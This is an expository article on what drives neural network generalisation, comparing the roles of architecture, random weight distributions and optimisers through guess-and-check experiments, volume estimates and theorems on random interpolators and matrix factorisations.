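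They then trained a convolutional classifier on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel, whose position also indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the network trained with SGD mostly classified by the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon mostly classified by the pixel. When the pixel in the training images was faint, the SGD-trained network was better at recognising digits without the pixel, but when it was bright, the Muon-trained network was better.

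Another experiment used a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected by a shared layer. The task was the same for every input-output pairing, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the 35 unseen pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised the training pairings.

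Untrained image generators may behave differently, but denoising by early stopping depends on the network fitting strong patterns before weak ones. An optimiser that evens out the speeds at which it fits them could remove that order. Adam also evens out speeds, though separately for each weight, and it denoises well. Early stopping relies on the order in which patterns appear in the image, and rescaling the updates to each weight does not simply reverse that order.

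Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks from identical starting weights on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which accounts for how weights affect one another's gradients. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden values varied in fewer independent directions. The researchers tuned each optimiser's settings separately, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the update rule was not the only difference.

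Some differences between optimisers hold across architectures. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) compares optimisers by how well one can reconstruct training images from a trained classifier's weights. Muon's weights gave the closest reconstructions under every image prior, with similarity scores between 0.431 and 0.660, while Adam's never exceeded 0.344. Adam also came last for every architecture. Because this effect is so consistent, it is easier to attribute to the optimiser than the denoising results are, where Adam's advantage ranges from nothing to fourteen decibels.

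### Splitting the credit

Tachella and colleagues' scores with a noise input show why no fixed share of the result belongs to the architecture. Start with the one-layer network and gradient descent, at 15.2 dB, and end with the encoder-decoder and Adam, at 29.2 dB. The total gain is 14.0 dB, and there are two ways to get there:

| Order of the changes | Gain from the optimiser | Gain from the architecture |
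|---|---|---|
| Optimiser first | 4.4 dB | 9.6 dB |
| Architecture first | 14.2 dB | −0.2 dB |

Both rows describe the same four experiments. About 9.8 dB appears only when the encoder-decoder and Adam are used together, and it cannot be assigned to either from these figures. An experimenter would conclude that the choice between these networks matters a great deal if they used only Adam, but hardly at all if they used only gradient descent.

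The earlier architecture comparisons that used Adam therefore measure only what upsampling, depth and skip connections contribute under Adam. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found a preference for smooth images when they tested fixed filters under gradient descent, so that preference does not require Adam's adaptive step sizes.

The 9.8 dB figure is uncertain because the gradient descent scores come from incomplete fits. If a longer or better-tuned run of the encoder-decoder had at least reproduced the noisy image, it would have scored 20.2 dB, and Adam's advantage on that network would be at most 9.0 dB instead of 14.2 dB.

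## Replacing the optimiser with random guessing: the experiments

Experimenters can test what the architecture and the weight distribution achieve without an optimiser by drawing random weights until the network gives the right outputs. This is only feasible on small tasks. Random weights occasionally sort sixteen pictures correctly into two classes, but nobody could restore a 512 × 512 colour photograph this way, because all 786,432 values would have to be right at once. Networks found by random guessing can classify new images far better than chance. Gradient descent does better still if it starts from suitable weights. An early comparison found little difference between the two methods, but it had started gradient descent from unsuitable weights.

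### Random networks and simple rules

A classifier with random weights gives every possible input a label, so choosing random weights also chooses a random rule for labelling inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied which rules come up most often. Boolean functions, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each string of bits, are a convenient test case. There are 128 strings of seven bits and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, different rules. Some of these rules are many orders of magnitude more likely than others, and the likely ones are simple. If all the rules were equally likely, a billion random networks would almost certainly compute a billion different rules.

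"Simple" here means having a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a rule f is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can compute this length, so researchers use the compressed size of the rule's outputs instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue from algorithmic information theory that a random network computes f with a probability of at most about

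2^(−aK(f) − b),

where a and b do not depend on f. If a is 1, a rule that takes 20 more bits to describe has a ceiling about a million times lower. The formula gives only a ceiling, so a simple rule can also be rare, but a complicated one cannot be common.

Part of this bias follows from the correlations in the previous discussion of random weights. In a wide ReLU network without added constants, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.74 after five. Two such outputs have the same sign with probability

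½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is their correlation. If the sign is the label, the two inputs get the same label 60% of the time with one hidden layer and 77% of the time with five, compared with 50% for a rule chosen at random. Random networks therefore lean towards giving everything the same label, which is the simplest rule of all.

### Which components set the complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that this preference is not common to all networks. They drew random weights for small fully connected networks with two inputs, computed the output on a 64 × 64 grid of input points, and treated the result as a grey image. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency in that image,

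C(f) = Σ |F(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ |F(k)|,

where F(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, gave closely correlated results.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and other variants of ReLU | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
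| Tanh, Gaussian and sine functions | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Keep complexity near the lowest level at any depth |
| Multiplying internal values by one another | Raises complexity |

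ReLU is insensitive to weight size because doubling all the weights and constants of a layer doubles its output but leaves the pattern unchanged. Tanh, by contrast, is almost a straight line for small inputs and almost a step for large ones, so larger weights turn gentle slopes into sudden jumps. The seven-bit tests in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

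Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low frequencies. Its output is a sum of sine waves whose amplitudes and phases are the weights, so random weights produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

"Frequency" means something different here than it did for image generators. A coordinate network takes a position in the picture as input, so a high-frequency function produces a detailed picture. A classifier takes a whole image as input, and its function is high-frequency if the label often changes between similar images. A finely detailed photograph can therefore be easy to classify with a low-frequency function. For this reason, Teney and colleagues consider the biases of convolutional generators largely unrelated to the ones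 they measured.

A preference for simplicity helps only when the right answer is simple. In one test, networks had to add up a list of whole numbers, divide by M and report whether the remainder was small. When M is smaller, the correct answer changes more often as the sum increases, which makes the rule harder. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other nonlinear functions learned all three rules once the researchers multiplied the input to each nonlinear function by a suitable constant. The harder rules needed a larger constant, which makes random networks more complex.

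In these tests, the complexity of a random network correlates with that of the trained one, but the starting weights may not be the cause. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that already computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and the trained network was not complex. They conclude that the architecture influences both the starting function and the solution, and they reject earlier work that attributed the solution's complexity to that of the starting function.

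### Do trained networks follow the same odds?

If random networks favour certain rules, a trained network might simply end up with whichever rule is most common among those that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities. One is the chance that training ends at the rule f. The other is the chance that random weights compute f, given that they fit the training set S:

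P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

Here P(S) is the total probability of all rules that fit, and any rule that does not fit has probability zero. To make the rules countable, they defined each one by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples. They then trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopped each as soon as it classified the training set perfectly, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. For the random networks, they used the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks, because they could not sample enough random networks directly.

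The probability that SGD found a given rule was strongly correlated with that rule's probability under random weights, for several architectures and on digits, clothing images, film reviews and radar data. The probability under random weights varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found rules from the tiny fraction with the highest probability. Adam and three other optimisers gave slightly different distributions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the primary reason why over-parameterised networks generalise, and that the optimiser has a secondary effect.

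The two-pixel toy generator shows a case where the agreement is exact. Random weights that put the visible pixel at 10 give a missing pixel with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If gradient descent instead starts from weights (a0, b0) and fits the visible pixel, the missing pixel ends at

8 + 0.6 a0 − 1.8 b0.

When a0 and b0 come from the same standard normal distribution, this too has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Gradient descent then produces exactly the same distribution of solutions as random guessing. But if the starting weights are five times smaller, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.4 and nearly every run ends close to 8. The agreement therefore depends on the size of the starting weights, even in a linear model.

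The correlation calls for caution for other reasons too. When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, those from training and random guessing can agree closely on a logarithmic scale even if training finds certain rules ten times as often. If those rules are the accurate ones, training can considerably raise test accuracy. The experiments with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, also compared only rules that training had found. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so the result need not apply to practical ones. Guess and check does not rely on that approximation.

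### What guess and check costs

Guess and check redraws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, so a step size, stopping time or gradient cannot affect the result.

Random guessing takes many attempts. A rule that labels two classes by coin toss matches n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. At that rate, collecting 2,000 networks that fit 16 examples takes about 131 million draws. With ten classes, fitting 16 examples takes about 10¹⁶ draws per network.

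Real networks are not coin tosses, and with very few examples they can be even less likely to fit. Take two perpendicular inputs that should get opposite labels. The wide network with five hidden layers gives them different labels 23% of the time and gets both right half as often, in about 12% of draws, whereas coin tosses succeed in 25%. Peleg and Hein mention the same effect of a bias towards constant answers. With more examples, a simplicity bias can work the other way and make a simple correct rule far more likely than 1/2ⁿ. (Theorists have studied when this is enough to guarantee good results.)

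### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used guess and check to test whether good classifiers need gradient descent. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, to classify images from two classes at a time, taken from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each training set had between 2 and 32 images, and they drew each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. The network had more than 10,000 weights. In slides on the work, they point out that it could classify the whole training set correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so a lack of bad solutions cannot explain good results.

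The guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear classifiers. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, state it precisely. The volume of a set of weight settings is its probability when one draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training data. According to the hypothesis, settings that generalise well have a much greater volume than settings that do not. An optimiser would then find a network that generalises well simply because most networks that fit the training data do.

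The reported match between guessing and SGD held only for networks with similar losses. Doubling the weights of the last layer makes a correct ReLU classifier more confident and lowers its loss without changing any predicted labels, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled every layer to a standard size before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this loss and compared accuracy within each bin. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better than guessing without the bins, since most guessed networks have a high loss.

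If SGD reliably moves to networks with a lower loss and those networks generalise better, then sorting by loss removes part of SGD's bias from the comparison. The within-bin result can therefore show that two networks with equal losses tend to be equally good, but not that guessing and SGD give equally good networks.

### How the starting weights hid the difference

Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights in the original experiment had also put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 LeNets on eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, then found 2,000 others by guess and check. They measured test accuracy on the 2,008 zeros and sevens in the standard test set.

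| Method | Random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Kaiming | 96.3% |

Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, gives weights a smaller spread in layers where each unit has more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has the same spread however many inputs there are. A rough calculation from the sizes of LeNet's five layers shows that this uniform distribution makes the final output about a thousand times as large as Kaiming initialisation does.

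Such large outputs switch off the training signal. For two classes, the loss on an example is

log(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 0.1, the slope is 0.48 and the example still pushes the weights to improve. Multiply the output by a thousand and the margin becomes 100, which reduces the slope to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. SGD still corrects the examples that the network gets wrong, but it practically stops once they are all right. The boundary between the classes can then lie very close to some of the training images.

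Guess and check does not have this problem. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number rescales the scores without changing which is higher, so the size of the weights doesn't affect whether a guessed network fits or how well it classifies. The range of −1 to 1 therefore weakened only SGD. When Peleg and Hein shrank the range to between −0.2 and 0.2, SGD improved considerably and guess and check stayed the same, which confirms that the size of the weights was the problem.

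They then started SGD from 500 guessed networks that already classified all 16 images correctly. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. These networks had no training errors, so SGD must have moved them from ordinary solutions to better ones. On this task, the best solutions occupy a small part of the volume, contrary to the hypothesis. Even without an optimiser, though, the guessed networks classified more than four in five new images correctly, despite being selected using only 16.

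### A measure that changes with width

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that guess and check works better in wider networks, which would mean that width increases the volume of good solutions. This result depended on how they compared losses. Their method divides the margin by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Peleg and Hein wanted a measure closer to the distance between an image and the class boundary. That distance is at least

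|m| / L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the most it can change per unit of change in the image.

The product of Frobenius norms is an upper bound on L that is loose when layers are wide. A layer that passes k values through unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever its width, but its Frobenius norm is √k, which is 2 for four units and 10 for a hundred. Two networks can therefore have the same margin and the same sensitivity to the image, yet the wider one gets a higher normalised loss. Among networks in the same loss bin, the wider ones tend to have unusually large distances to the boundary, so width appears to help.

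Peleg and Hein replaced the product with an estimate of L, the steepest slope at any of the training or test images. Within a bin of this new loss, the accuracy of guessed networks fell as width increased, the opposite of the earlier result. The estimate also has a weakness, because the slope might be steeper between the images. They therefore drew their main conclusions from average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

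### Width and depth

In the width experiments, LeNet had between 269 and 43,746 weights, and every version could fit all the training sets. The test accuracy of networks trained with SGD rose with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The accuracy of guessed networks stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fitted the data also stayed about the same. A fully connected network and a small ResNet gave similar results. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found networks with larger distances to the class boundary as width increased.

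This matches the finding that width leaves the complexity of random networks unchanged. Width has no effect without SGD, but crediting the optimiser alone is slightly misleading because SGD achieves less in narrower networks. The gain comes from the combination, as with the encoder-decoder and Adam. In another test, the narrowest LeNet generalised well after training on 400 images, so good weights exist in the narrow network too, but SGD did not find them with few examples.

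Peleg and Hein also tested depth by removing layers from a narrow LeNet one at a time, from five layers and 4,753 weights to two layers and 198 weights. Guessed networks always did worse with more layers, and networks trained with SGD did worse or stayed the same. Because both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. The number of weights is unlikely to be the cause, because widening the network added many more weights without hurting the guessed networks.

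It is less clear why depth hurts. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training set, and Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that they compute more complex functions. The correlations derived above suggest another explanation. Depth makes a wide ReLU network more likely to give every image the same label, and such a network rarely fits a training set with equal numbers of zeros and sevens. Consistent with this, Teney and colleagues found that complexity did not rise with depth in ReLU networks. Measuring how often the random LeNets give all images the same label would help decide between the two explanations. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

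### Why "volume" depends on the parametrisation

Teney and colleagues consider "loss landscapes" a misleading name for what guess and check reveals. They reproduced the good results of Chiang and colleagues using squared error instead of cross-entropy, so changing the loss made little difference. The effect disappeared when they used the network made of sine waves, which changes how the weights map to functions. In their view, random sampling finds good networks because nearly all weight settings of a ReLU network compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the data usually extends well to new cases.

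The mapping from weights to functions, called the parametrisation, matters because "uniform" has no meaning without it. If points in a disc are picked by choosing an angle and a distance from the centre uniformly, half of them lie within half the radius, which is only a quarter of the disc's area. Choosing horizontal and vertical positions uniformly within the disc would put a quarter of the points there. Similarly, two networks may compute the same functions but assign them very different volumes of weight space.

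The volume hypothesis also makes no definite prediction until a task is specified. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test examples as well as the training set and the network. Good solutions take up most of a ReLU network's volume if the true rule is simple, but bad ones do if the true rule resembles the remainder task. They therefore regard the simplicity bias as more basic, and large volumes of good solutions as its consequence on suitable tasks.

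### Larger training sets

Sixteen images are enough to prove that SGD can have a bias of its own, since this takes only one clear example. They give little evidence of how much that bias contributes when a network trains on thousands of images in many classes. Chiang and colleagues tried somewhat larger training sets with two other methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other searches at random around the best network so far. Both gave accuracy similar to SGD's, but they follow a path through the weight space, and the researchers accept that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

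Another way around the cost is to estimate volumes without waiting for lucky guesses. The Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, wanders through the weight space by making small random changes. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of the volume with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm accepts a move to new accuracies A′ and Q′ with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

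and raises the estimate for wherever it ends up. Common combinations become less and less attractive, which drives the walk towards rare ones, including networks that fit the whole training set. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, g is proportional to the true volumes. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this to a small network that separates points on spirals. Among the networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks.

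Pakman and colleagues ran a parallel version of the Wang-Landau algorithm on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with all ten classes and up to 600 training images. Guess and check could not have handled a problem this large, and even these runs took up to 27 days. They restricted each weight to −1 or 1 so that the weight settings could be counted. The table shows their results averaged over three small convolutional networks. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training set, and "trained" is the accuracy after gradient training that uses the full training set at each step.

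| Dataset | Training images | Random | Trained | Gap in points | Errors, random relative to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 29.6% | 57.8% | 28.2 | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 300 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 13.4 | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 12.7 | 2.0 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 32.5% | 57.9% | 25.4 | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 13.7 | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 8.7 | 1.4 times |

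The gap shrinks as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They suggest this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes for larger training sets. In many of that study's examples, the most common solutions generalised as well as or better than those found by SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

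The last column of the table supports this conclusion only on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, random solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and twice as many with 600. When training uses small batches, the ratio stays at about 1.5. Both methods improve with more data, so the gap in percentage points would shrink even if the relative advantage of training stayed the same. Most of the narrowing happens before 300 images, and for one of the three networks on MNIST, the gap grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

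The restriction to two weight values also limits the comparison. Gradient descent needs small adjustments, so the researchers used Adam to adjust ordinary weights and rounded them to −1 or 1 to compute the output. A network with ordinary weights might train better, and its volumes might also be different. Width had a different effect here than it had for Peleg and Hein. Doubling the number of units in the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random solutions in five of six cases, by up to 2.4 points. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the particular networks and datasets.

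## When randomly drawn networks provably generalise, and when they do not

Guess and check is practical only for small experiments, but theorems can cover networks and datasets of any size. Random networks that fit their training data provably generalise if a much smaller network could also explain the data and there are enough examples. They provably fail to generalise in very wide matrix factorisations, where a random network that fits the data predicts new measurements no better than one drawn without any data.

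### Hiding a small network in a large one

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that a small network produces all the labels. A larger network can compute the same function in many ways, because once its surplus units have no influence on the output, the weights that feed those units can take any value.

A small example shows how to count these copies. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a network has ten inputs, one layer of hidden units and one output, whose sign is the class. The small network has 2 hidden units and the large one has 20, so the large one has 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 weights and 3²²⁰ possible settings. It copies the small network if

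- the 20 input weights of two hidden units match those of the small network,
- the output weights of these two units match as well, and
- the output weights of the other 18 units are zero.

These conditions fix 40 weights and leave 180 free, so at least 3¹⁸⁰ settings compute the small network's function. That is at least 3⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, of all possible settings.

That share is tiny, but with enough examples, bad networks that fit are even rarer. A bad network, meaning one that misclassifies at least 10% of new cases, gets 550 independent examples right with a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁶. The copies always fit, so among the settings that fit all 550 examples, they outnumber the bad networks by more than a million to one on average. With only 100 examples, a bad network could fit with a probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high for this count to guarantee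 generalisation.

In general, let p be the probability that random weights compute the correct function. A random fitting network has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n exceeds

(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

In the example, −ln p is at most 44, so 550 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A standard bound that counts all 220 weights would require about 2,450.

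Buzaglo and colleagues attribute the effect to redundancy and illustrate it with random strings of bits that encode programs. A program stops at the first end marker, and any later bits are ignored. Among all 100-bit strings, a program that needs 10 bits appears 2⁹⁰ times, while one that needs all 100 appears once. Short programs would lose this advantage if one instead drew from a list containing each valid program once.

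### Why width still has a cost

Each extra hidden unit in the example adds one output weight that has to be zero. Doubling the hidden layer to 40 units raises the requirement from 550 examples to 770.

Copying a smaller network fixes more weights in deeper networks, because each copied unit must receive no input from the surplus units in the layer before it. If the copy uses 10 of the 1,000 units in each layer, it fixes about 10,000 weights per layer. Buzaglo and colleagues show that an adjustable scale for each unit, similar to the scales in normalisation layers, reduces this number to about 2,100. Setting one scale to zero switches off a whole unit, so its connections to other units don't have to be switched off individually. For convolutional networks, the calculation counts channels instead of units.

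### Continuous weights

If weights can take any value in a range, exact copies have probability zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore measure the volume of weight settings close to a copy. They study ReLU networks of width W (units per layer) and depth D (layers), with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. A network fits if each of its n training outputs is within a tolerance τ of its target.

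They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which a random fitting network is wrong by more than τ is then below

(C w W D ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n.

C is a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The term ln q reflects how precisely the copy's weights must be set, and is at most d + 2 times a logarithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate scales as wdWD/n.

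The factors W and D come from the way the copy works. In each layer, w units do the work of the small network and W − w units are surplus:

- The weights between working units stay close to their values in the small network.
- The surplus units have strongly negative constants and receive almost nothing from the working units, so ReLU sets their output to zero.
- The weights that leave surplus units can take any value, because they multiply zero.

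Each of the W units in a layer therefore has w incoming weights and one constant that must stay within narrow ranges. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, that makes 11,000 constrained weights out of 1,001,000. Doubling the width doubles the number of constrained weights, which is why the bound grows with W. It grows with D because the same constraints apply in every layer. (If the small network is shallower, the extra layers simply pass its values on, since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.)

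The factor d arises because a small error in an early weight can grow from layer to layer. If this error doubled in each of ten layers, the weights would have to be about a thousand times as precise. The volume of near-copies shrinks accordingly, and the bound contains the logarithm of that precision, which is proportional to depth. Madhow and Wang therefore examine how large the values inside the small network get, how much its output changes when its weights change slightly, and how far the weights can move before these limits fail. For some functions, they find deep, narrow networks whose sensitivity grows only in proportion to depth, which reduces the factor d to one logarithmic in d.

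### Corrupted labels

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the n training labels by a limited amount. A fitting network must reproduce these wrong labels too, which the small network cannot do. The proof therefore adds narrow spikes to the small network, each correcting the output at one corrupted point without changing it at the other training points. Spreading the spikes over all D layers, about m/D per layer, keeps the enlarged network narrow. The random network need not contain such spikes, which serve only to show that enough fitting weight settings exist.

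The error rate is then of order W(wD + m)d/n, again without logarithms. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, this bound stays at or above roughly W times that fraction, however much data is added. With a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 1, which every network satisfies. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the fraction of wrong labels is much smaller than 1/W.

### Wide matrix factorisations

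Alexander and colleagues study a problem in which guess and check can fail. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In a rank-one matrix, for example, all rows are multiples of a single row. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has nine free numbers, so 15 measurements may be enough to recover it, although they could not determine 25 arbitrary entries.

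The network is a product of random matrices,

X = F_d σ(F_{d−1} … σ(F_1)),

where d is the depth, σ is a nonlinear function (or nothing, in the linear case), and the width k is the size of the inner dimensions. The test error measures how well X predicts combinations of entries that the training measurements do not cover.

The width theorem assumes that the activation function σ is anti-symmetric (σ(−a) = −σ(a)), as in a tanh or linear network. The spread of the random weights shrinks with the width k as 1/√k, the usual Kaiming scaling. As the width grows, the probability that a random network that fits the training data has a low test error approaches the probability for a random network drawn without regard to that data. With Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k.

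The linear case with two factors shows the reason. Apart from a constant scale, each entry of the product is

X_ij = (1/√k) Σ_l a_il b_lj, with l running from 1 to k.

As in other wide random networks, this sum becomes Gaussian as k grows. Two entries in the same row share the values a_il but multiply them by independent numbers with mean zero, so they are uncorrelated and, in the Gaussian limit, independent. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries with equal variance has the same distribution in every direction, so the measured combinations carry no information about the combinations perpendicular to them.

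The entries of a narrow product remain somewhat dependent, because large entries tend to occur together. At width k, the average product of two squared entries in the same row is 1 + 2/k times what it would be if they were independent, which is 1.4 times at width 5 and 1.02 times at width 100. The theorem does not cover ReLU factorisations. By the earlier formula for random ReLU networks, entries in the same row of a factorisation with two factors would have a correlation of 0.32, however wide the network.

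Gradient descent can succeed where guess and check fails. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie for two linear factors. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Under that assumption, gradient descent from very small random weights closely recovers the hidden matrix, with a probability that approaches one as the width k grows. The variance of the starting weights is at most of order k^(−27/2), or about 10⁻²⁷ at width 100 if we ignore constants.

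### Deep matrix factorisations

Increasing the depth at a fixed width has the opposite effect. The depth theorem assumes linear factors with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the squared entries of their product sum to one. It also assumes that the hidden matrix has rank one and that its squared entries sum to one. The probability that a randomly drawn network that fits the training data has a large test error is then at most of order 1/d, where d is the depth.

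Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the difference, so the product approaches rank one. If each factor weakened the second-strongest direction by 20% relative to the strongest, the second would have 11% of the first's strength after ten factors and about 0.001% after fifty.

A nearly rank-one product that fits the measurements must also be close to the hidden matrix. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, and the theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of all such differences. A large error would therefore produce a large misfit. This argument depends on the hidden matrix having rank one, because depth pushes random products towards rank one whatever the hidden matrix is.

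### The experiment with 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on hidden 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 random measurements and eight trials per setting. They drew 100 million random networks per trial when varying the width, and a billion when varying the depth.

With two factors, the test error of guess and check rose with width until it matched that of random networks not selected to fit the training data. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh networks. With five units per layer, guess and check improved as depth increased from two to ten factors, and its test error approached that of gradient descent. Guess and check showed both trends with leaky ReLU too, which the theorems don't cover, but gradient descent was less accurate with leaky ReLU in the width experiment. Ordinary ReLU sets so many entries to zero that finding a fit would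 have taken too many draws.

The width experiment counted a network as fitting if its mean squared misfit was below 0.02, a loose threshold given that a matrix of zeros would score about 0.04. The depth experiment used a stricter threshold of 0.0035. The width theorem also keeps the threshold fixed as the network widens, so a strict enough threshold at each width might still restore good results. Alexander and colleagues rule out that possibility only in a special case with two linear factors, Gaussian weights and a square hidden matrix of zeros.

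### Why the theorems are compatible

| Theorem | Nonlinear function | Random weights | What counts as a fit | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Any with σ(0) = 0 | Uniform over a fixed set of values | All labels correct | Examples |
| Madhow and Wang | ReLU | Uniform in a fixed range | Every output within τ | Examples |
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Anti-symmetric | Spread shrinks as 1/√k | Average misfit below a fixed threshold | Width |
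| Alexander and colleagues, depth | None | Gaussian, product rescaled | Average misfit below a fixed threshold | Depth |

The last column matters most. The embedding results apply when the width is fixed and the number of examples grows, while the width theorem applies when the data are fixed and the network widens. If n stays fixed and W grows, the bound wdWD/n eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so it cannot conflict with the width theorem.

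The choice of nonlinear function matters less than it may seem, since the counting argument for discrete weights also covers tanh and linear networks. Madhow and Wang rely on ReLU because it can switch off surplus units completely even when their weights vary a little. The width theorem depends on the scaling of the weights, which keeps the entries of the product at a constant size as they become Gaussian.

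Some dependence on width is unavoidable in matrix factorisation, because a better-than-chance guarantee for 15 measurements that did not weaken with width would contradict the width theorem. Whether it is also unavoidable for ReLU classifiers is an open question. Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks were about equally accurate at most widths, whereas the embedding bound gets worse with width. The bound counts only near-copies of one small network, and other good solutions may add to the volume.

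One theorem removes the dependence on width for linear networks. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) considers random networks that reproduce noiseless training outputs exactly and have either a smooth nonlinear activation function, such as tanh, or none. Each training example removes at least one dimension from the set of incorrect weight settings that still fit the data. With enough examples, almost every setting that fits is correct, and the test error is exactly zero.

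For ordinary networks, the threshold still grows with width. If we add constants to the earlier example with 2 and 20 hidden units, 44 examples are enough, far fewer than 550, partly because an exact number carries more information than a class label. For deep linear networks, the threshold is one more than the number of weights in the small network, however large the other network is. This does not contradict the width theorem, because each example here includes the complete output for one input. That many examples determine a linear map, so any linear network that fits them is correct, whether random or trained.

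### What gradient descent adds

In wide factorisations, random weights provide no useful preference, so all of the improvement over chance comes from gradient descent. But gradient descent also needs the factorisation, because if it adjusted the 25 entries directly, the unmeasured combinations would keep their starting values, just as missing pixels do without a generator. Gradient descent therefore does better than guess and check because it is applied to a product of matrices and starts from tiny weights.

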